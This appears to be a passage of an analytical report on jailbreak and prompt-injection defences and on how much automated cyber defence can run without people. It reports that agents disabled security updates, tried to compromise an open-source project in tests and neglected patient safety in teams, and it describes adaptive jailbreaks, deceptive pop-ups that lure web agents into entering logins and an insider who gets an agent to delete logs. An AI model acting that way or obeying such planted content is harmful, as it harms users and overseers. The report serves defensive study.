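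Most of the rise came from repeated attempts rather than from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 64% of requests, so repetition alone is enough to explain a rate of 45%. Vaguer refusals would therefore help little. Suspending accounts after repeated flags might help more, but nobody can limit attempts on a model that attackers run themselves.

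A real attacker could also easily make more than ten attempts, because attacking one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

### What does another layer add?

Suppose two layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through. A second layer can also add false alarms. If either layer can refuse a request and each wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, together they wrongly refuse almost 2%, unless they make the same mistakes.

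The fixed test on Qwen shows that layered defences may not act independently. The reminder alone cut attack success to 69% of the undefended rate, and spotlighting alone cut it to 60%. If these effects were independent, using both would have cut the rate from 34% to about 14%, but Bayoumi and colleagues measured 18.3%, only slightly lower than with spotlighting alone. Both defences rely on the model to obey an added instruction, so a prompt that gets it to ignore one will often get it to ignore the other. Reviewing the answer cut the rate further, from 18.3% to 9.7%, because the review doesn't depend on those instructions.

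The adaptive test also suggests that the two defences tend to fail on the same requests, though less strongly than it first appears. Of the requests on which the attacker beat spotlighting, it also beat the reminder on 73%. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would have been 60% even if the two defences failed independently.

The review also caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of its 64 on Llama, and the added instructions caused the rest. The review's weakness is that the model checks its own answers. A model that fails to detect harm while writing an answer may also fail to detect it while reading one, which may be why the layered defence did so much worse on Qwen.

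Anthropic uses classifiers that are separate from the model. According to SecurityWeek, it argues that an attacker who overcomes the model's refusals hasn't disabled the classifiers. That is true, but the two defences don't fail independently, since one well-disguised request can get past both.

An attacker who can tell which layer refused also has an advantage. If each of two independent layers stops 99 of every 100 attempts, an attacker who has to get past both at once by luck needs about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can find a way past the first layer, then reuse it while working on the second, needs about 200.

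### Defences for web agents

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues gave the attacker more information in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026). They tested agents on mock websites with misleading pop-ups designed to get an agent to enter login details, grant a permission or download a file. One agent worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker knew each defence's rules and prompts but not its weights. It could try up to ten versions of a page, with feedback from the defence or the agent after each. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times.

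The table shows how often the attacker reached the final goal, for five of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed pages | Screenshot agent, adapted pages | Browser agent, fixed pages | Browser agent, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (checks screenshots) | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
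| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD-2B (checks page content) | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| Warning in the prompt (from the WASP benchmark) | 97.2% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 97.4% |

Across all the defences, adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on both agents. The fixed pages already averaged 78% on the screenshot agent and 81% on the browser agent, so adaptation explains only part of that figure. Most of the defences hardly worked on the fixed pages, although several had cut attack success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that stated their harmful request openly.

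SnapGuard had the best results on the fixed pages, partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of a page's visual complexity, which the test pages set off because they looked plain. DeAction held up best on the browser agent, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

An attacker doesn't need access to the agent under attack. Pages adapted to agents built on one Qwen model also succeeded 84% to 95% of the time, without changes, on agents built on two other models. The jailbreaks in the layered-defence study transferred far less well, with only 7% of the prompts that beat a defended Qwen also working when the researchers replayed them once on Llama behind the same defence. The pages probably transfer better because web agents in general click through ordinary-looking notices, while the prompts exploited weaknesses specific to one model.

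Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Attack success fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the screenshot agent and to 76.7% on the browser agent. They measured attack success on a fixed set of pages and report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so how well it would resist one is unknown.

All the agents used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and larger commercial agents may be harder to mislead. The results still favour designs that limit what an agent can do after it clicks a pop-up, since these designs don't depend on recognising the pop-up.

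### Missing attacks and flagging harmless prompts

In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested how often detectors missed adaptive attacks and how often they flagged harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. The attacker had full access to the model's weights and the detector. The table shows the results for Llama 2, including those for MTK, their own layer-by-layer detector.

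| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Adaptive attacks caught | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 9% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 2% |

On a second model, Vicuna, the first four caught no adaptive attacks and MTK caught 85%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the same detectors miss too many attacks and flag too many harmless prompts, so moving the threshold can't fix both problems. Their figures support this for HSF and, more weakly, for GradSafe. HiddenDetect and SaP flagged few of the alarming but harmless prompts, so their main problem is missed attacks. SelfDefend, which had no adaptive test, caught 99% of ordinary attacks but flagged 55% of the harmless prompts.

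Training on more harmless prompts of this kind reduced false alarms, but sometimes the defence then caught far fewer attacks. SelfDefend's false alarm rate fell to 26%, and it still caught 99% of attacks. SaP's false alarm rate fell from 3% to 1%, but it caught only 41% of attacks, down from 73%.

MTK's results are promising, but its inventors also designed the attack on it. Because an attacker can't optimise directly against MTK's score, the inventors used an approximation, and a better approximation might make the attack succeed more often. Both models in the test are small and old. The test also assumes that the attacker has full access to the model, which is realistic if the weights are published but not if the model is hosted.

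### How long do experts need?

The UK's AISI has tested the safeguards of leading commercial systems by measuring how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique to break the second's. By then, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

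Protection varied by type of request and by model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributed most of the differences in resistance to how much effort developers put into defence.

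In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The six hours needed to get hacking tips suggests that stronger protection has spread beyond biology, although the systems and requests differ too much to compare this directly with the earlier 10 minutes.

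These are the times specialists needed to find a jailbreak. AISI expects novices to need far longer, but anyone who obtains a finished jailbreak can use it at once.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They estimated how much money an attacker using their software would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

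| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The estimates assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. If Claude refuses an attacker, they can try Grok, so strong safeguards on one model mainly prevent misuse of abilities that less protected models lack.

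### What should "holding" mean?

If a single breach counts as failure, none of these defences holds. That standard also treats trivial and serious breaches alike, as the case of Claude Fable 5 shows. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same.

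Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company thinks complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It has drafted a scale with its partners that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0.

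Such a scale is more informative than a count of breaches, but the developer can still judge severity generously. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", which is a much weaker claim than having found no jailbreaks at all. Outsiders also need to know about the less severe ones.

A developer could instead aim to make each jailbreak expensive to find. A cost of $14,000 would deter a hobbyist but not a government, and an attacker who reuses a jailbreak for 1,000 requests pays only $14 for each. A high search cost therefore protects best when the developer also blocks jailbreaks quickly.

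Suppose an attacker needs s hours to find a new jailbreak, the developer needs r hours to notice and fix it, and the attacker then starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

r / (s + r)

If the search takes seven hours and the fix takes a day, an attacker has a working jailbreak 77% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, the developer would have to find and fix each jailbreak within about 47 minutes. Holding experts off for seven hours instead of 10 minutes is a great improvement, but it doesn't yet give a developer much time to respond.

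Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Since June, Anthropic has opened a programme for reports on Fable 5 and begun setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Safeguards can also delay misuse on a longer timescale. AISI expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to develop, so that they eventually appear in models with weak safeguards or none. If safeguards on the leading models resist attack for some months, defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare for misuse.

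## How much of the response can run without a person?

A developer who has 47 minutes to find and fix a jailbreak can't wait for several departments to approve each step, so software has to carry out some of the response alone. Which parts it can handle safely depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it.

Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being right. Acting on a real attack prevents harm H, and acting on a false alarm causes harm M. An automatic response does more good than no response when

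p × H > (1 − p) × M

If only 1% of alarms are real, which is plausible where attacks are rare, H has to be about 100 times M. Withholding an answer can often meet that condition because an innocent user loses little, but suspending a business customer's account often can't. M also grows the longer a mistake lasts, so a company that answers appeals within an hour can automate more than one that takes a week.

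When a person is available to decide, software should act first only if the harm an attacker could do before that person decides outweighs the harm from the extra mistakes the software would make.

### From a withheld answer to a changed program

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | How someone undoes it | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a reply | One lost answer | The user asks again | Software |
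| Moving a user to a weaker model | Worse answers for a while | The provider restores access | Software, with checks on users who want access back |
| Suspending an account | Lost work or a broken product | The provider grants an appeal | Software and investigators |
| Revoking a credential | Programs that use it stop working | The owner issues a new one | Software for leaked keys, often staff for intrusions |
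| Isolating a machine | Everything that depends on it stops | Staff reconnect it | Software in some products, within limits the company sets |
| Changing software | New faults wherever the change is installed | Staff restore the old version, if the machine still starts | Usually people, though software can write the change |

Since OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, its software has sent some requests that look like risky cyber work to an older, less capable model. A security researcher whose harmless request is rerouted gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal, and can regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

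Suspending accounts involves more human work, at least in the large cases that developers publish. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into other organisations. According to its report that November, the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it identified them. An immediate ban protects the next victim, but the attacker also learns which accounts the company has noticed.

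Revoking a key is easy to automate when the evidence is clear. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, scans that code for leaked keys, and Anthropic automatically deactivates any Claude key found there. A key that anyone can read is unsafe whether or not someone has misused it, so p is close to 1. Intrusions are harder to recognise. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview had access for about two weeks before Anthropic found out, so faster revocation would have made little difference.

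Some security products, including Microsoft Defender, can isolate a machine automatically when they have strong evidence of an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, recommends in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* letting AI act alone only when an action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Disconnecting an office laptop usually meets this test, but disconnecting a hospital's prescription server may not, because patients can come to harm before anyone reconnects it.

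### Can software repair software?

The best public test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 under DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (2026) describes it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code.

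Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, or about 80% of those they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the patched share as 68% of the flaws identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes.

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws, CyberScoop reported. On planted flaws, they had done about equally well in both languages. Six flaws are too few to establish a difference between the languages, but success on planted flaws may overstate how well the systems would repair real C programs, which include most operating systems.

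DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but that isn't the average cost of a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could also be proof of a flaw or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. One system might have cost less per patch, because the seven teams worked on the same code and probably duplicated some effort.

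### Are people installing patches as fast as AI finds flaws?

By spring 2026, AI was finding flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, and within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how far the open-source findings had progressed by May 22, as reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

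| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 flaws to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

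Anthropic gives two less worrying reasons for the low number. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had also patched flaws without announcing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called the data "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, since attackers could use them, but it has less reason once users have installed the patch.

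Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview. They didn't have to report each flaw to a volunteer and wait. This suggests that much of the delay in open-source projects comes from checking and coordination, which fits Chismon's argument that defenders' problems are mostly political. The number of Linux patches reported in November suggests that maintainers may also be catching up.

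None of these figures measure how many machines have been patched. Attackers can also study a published patch to work out the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. The NCSC therefore warns that searching for flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

### What Britain is building

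Cyber Shield, which the NCSC outlined on July 7, 2026, is meant to shorten this delay across government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would probe a network for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended it in real time. Each organisation would control the agents on its own network, and the agents would share findings across organisations.

Automated scanning of British networks already runs in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC says some of the planned functions need significant research. It intends to start by finding weaknesses and move towards automated repair later (Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*). The July plan had no timetable, though the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, had spoken of a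 working system within five years (Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*).

One planned function is to block malicious internet domains automatically across the country. Software can reverse a block in moments, but a mistake could cut the whole country off from a legitimate service. An action that would be low-risk in one company may therefore need a person's approval at national scale.

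Security specialists quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* welcomed the idea but raised practical doubts:

- Many organisations run old systems that they can't patch quickly, and public bodies may struggle to pay for AI at this scale.
- A national scanner could produce findings that nobody acts on.
- Attackers often get in through weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems, which more advanced agents may not fix.

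The specialists work for security companies, so they have commercial interests of their own. The doubt about unused findings has the strongest support, because Glasswing ran into that problem within weeks. The doubt about basic weaknesses is less decisive, because the Australian Signals Directorate says AI can help find insecure settings and excessive permissions. Someone still has to correct them, though.

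### When the defender becomes the target

A defensive agent has to read what attackers write. Logs, suspicious emails and captured files may all contain planted instructions, and the agent may have permission to delete files or cut off users. Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent combines private data, untrusted text and the power to act, as a defensive agent does.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical case. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. Better judgement by the model might prevent this, but denying the agent's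 account write access to the logs would prevent it too.

If a defensive agent disconnects every machine that seems to be under attack, an attacker can shut down a legitimate service without controlling the agent, by making the service look compromised. A company can limit the damage by exempting critical services and by capping how many machines the agent may isolate before a person has to approve more. The cap also slows the response to a real attack that spreads quickly, so each company has to set it by judging whether a wrongful shutdown or a slow response would do more harm.

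Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. The same guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require restarts. In July 2026, a government-backed assessment found 19 cases of agents acting on real people or organisations across ten test runs, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to compromise an open-source project. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of harm outside the tests.

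### A faulty update in July 2024

The largest known failure of an automatic defence involved no AI agent. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file to help its security software recognise new attacks. The file required 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. As a result, the software read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

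CrowdStrike had an automatic check for such files, but the check also assumed that there would be 21 values, so it passed the faulty file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction. The change was reversible in principle, but reversing it took days because staff had to repair those machines by hand.

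CrowdStrike had sent the file to all the affected customers at once, and afterwards it began releasing such files in stages. If it had started with 1% of those machines and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for a little longer. The same trade-off applies to an AI system that writes and distributes repairs, and such a system can produce many more changes for someone to test.

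### Do several agents check better than one?

Cyber Shield would rely on many agents working together, and dividing the work may make each agent check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same Claude model. Each team had eight programmers and a manager that divided the job.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment showed which goal the agents favoured. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

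A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave a different ranking. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

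Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Group chats helped only some of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but on the news task Opus 4.6 was still 8 points behind.

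The study used only Claude models and included no cyber-defence tasks, so the size of the effect on a network is unknown. It still raises a problem for the five-country guidance, which recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, because copies of one model may not provide independent checks. The remedy also conflicts with least privilege, because an agent that can change every file is an attractive target. An agent that could only block changes would need less power, but teams with a similar arrangement in the study didn't reliably match single agents. In those teams, the manager couldn't edit files but had to approve each programmer's work and could send it back over safety concerns.

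### How much autonomy does government guidance allow?

The five-country guidance, published in May 2026, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. They can add autonomy in stages, but people should approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A request to delete logs should wait for a person's approval, and agents should have no write access to logs. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants a person to approve destructive steps during recovery, such as restoring a system from an older copy.

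Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three levels of human oversight set out in interim advice that the NCSC published on August 20. People can approve each action beforehand, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to work unreviewed. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technical limits, such as a restricted environment and short-lived credentials. It also suggests that organisations run early experiments during office hours, when staff are around to watch.

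This caution is hard to reconcile with Cyber Shield, whose blue agents would make significant changes to critical networks in real time. The two are compatible only if the agents gain autonomy after tests show that they can be trusted with it. The NCSC's plan to test first and expand later implies roughly this.

A person who spends two minutes on each approval decision can review only 240 actions in an eight-hour shift, and may stop reading requests carefully after approving hundreds of sensible ones. The Australian guidance lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI. Organisations therefore get more from human approval if they reserve it for the few actions that could do serious damage.

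Every organisation should also be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, in the NCSC's words. Besides ending the program, staff may have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. But switching off a defensive agent during an attack may be what the attacker wants. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how their defence would continue if its AI tools failed or an attacker took them over. Fixed rules and trained staff have to be ready before that happens.

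### When does the law require a report?

Automated containment doesn't remove the duty to report an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

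These duties cover far fewer attacks than a security team deals with. Under the California law, for example, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Most jailbreaks and distillation campaigns wouldn't qualify, so the public will still learn about them mostly from voluntary reports. Software can preserve the logs and alert the legal team within seconds, but a person will usually have to judge whether the event meets the legal definition.
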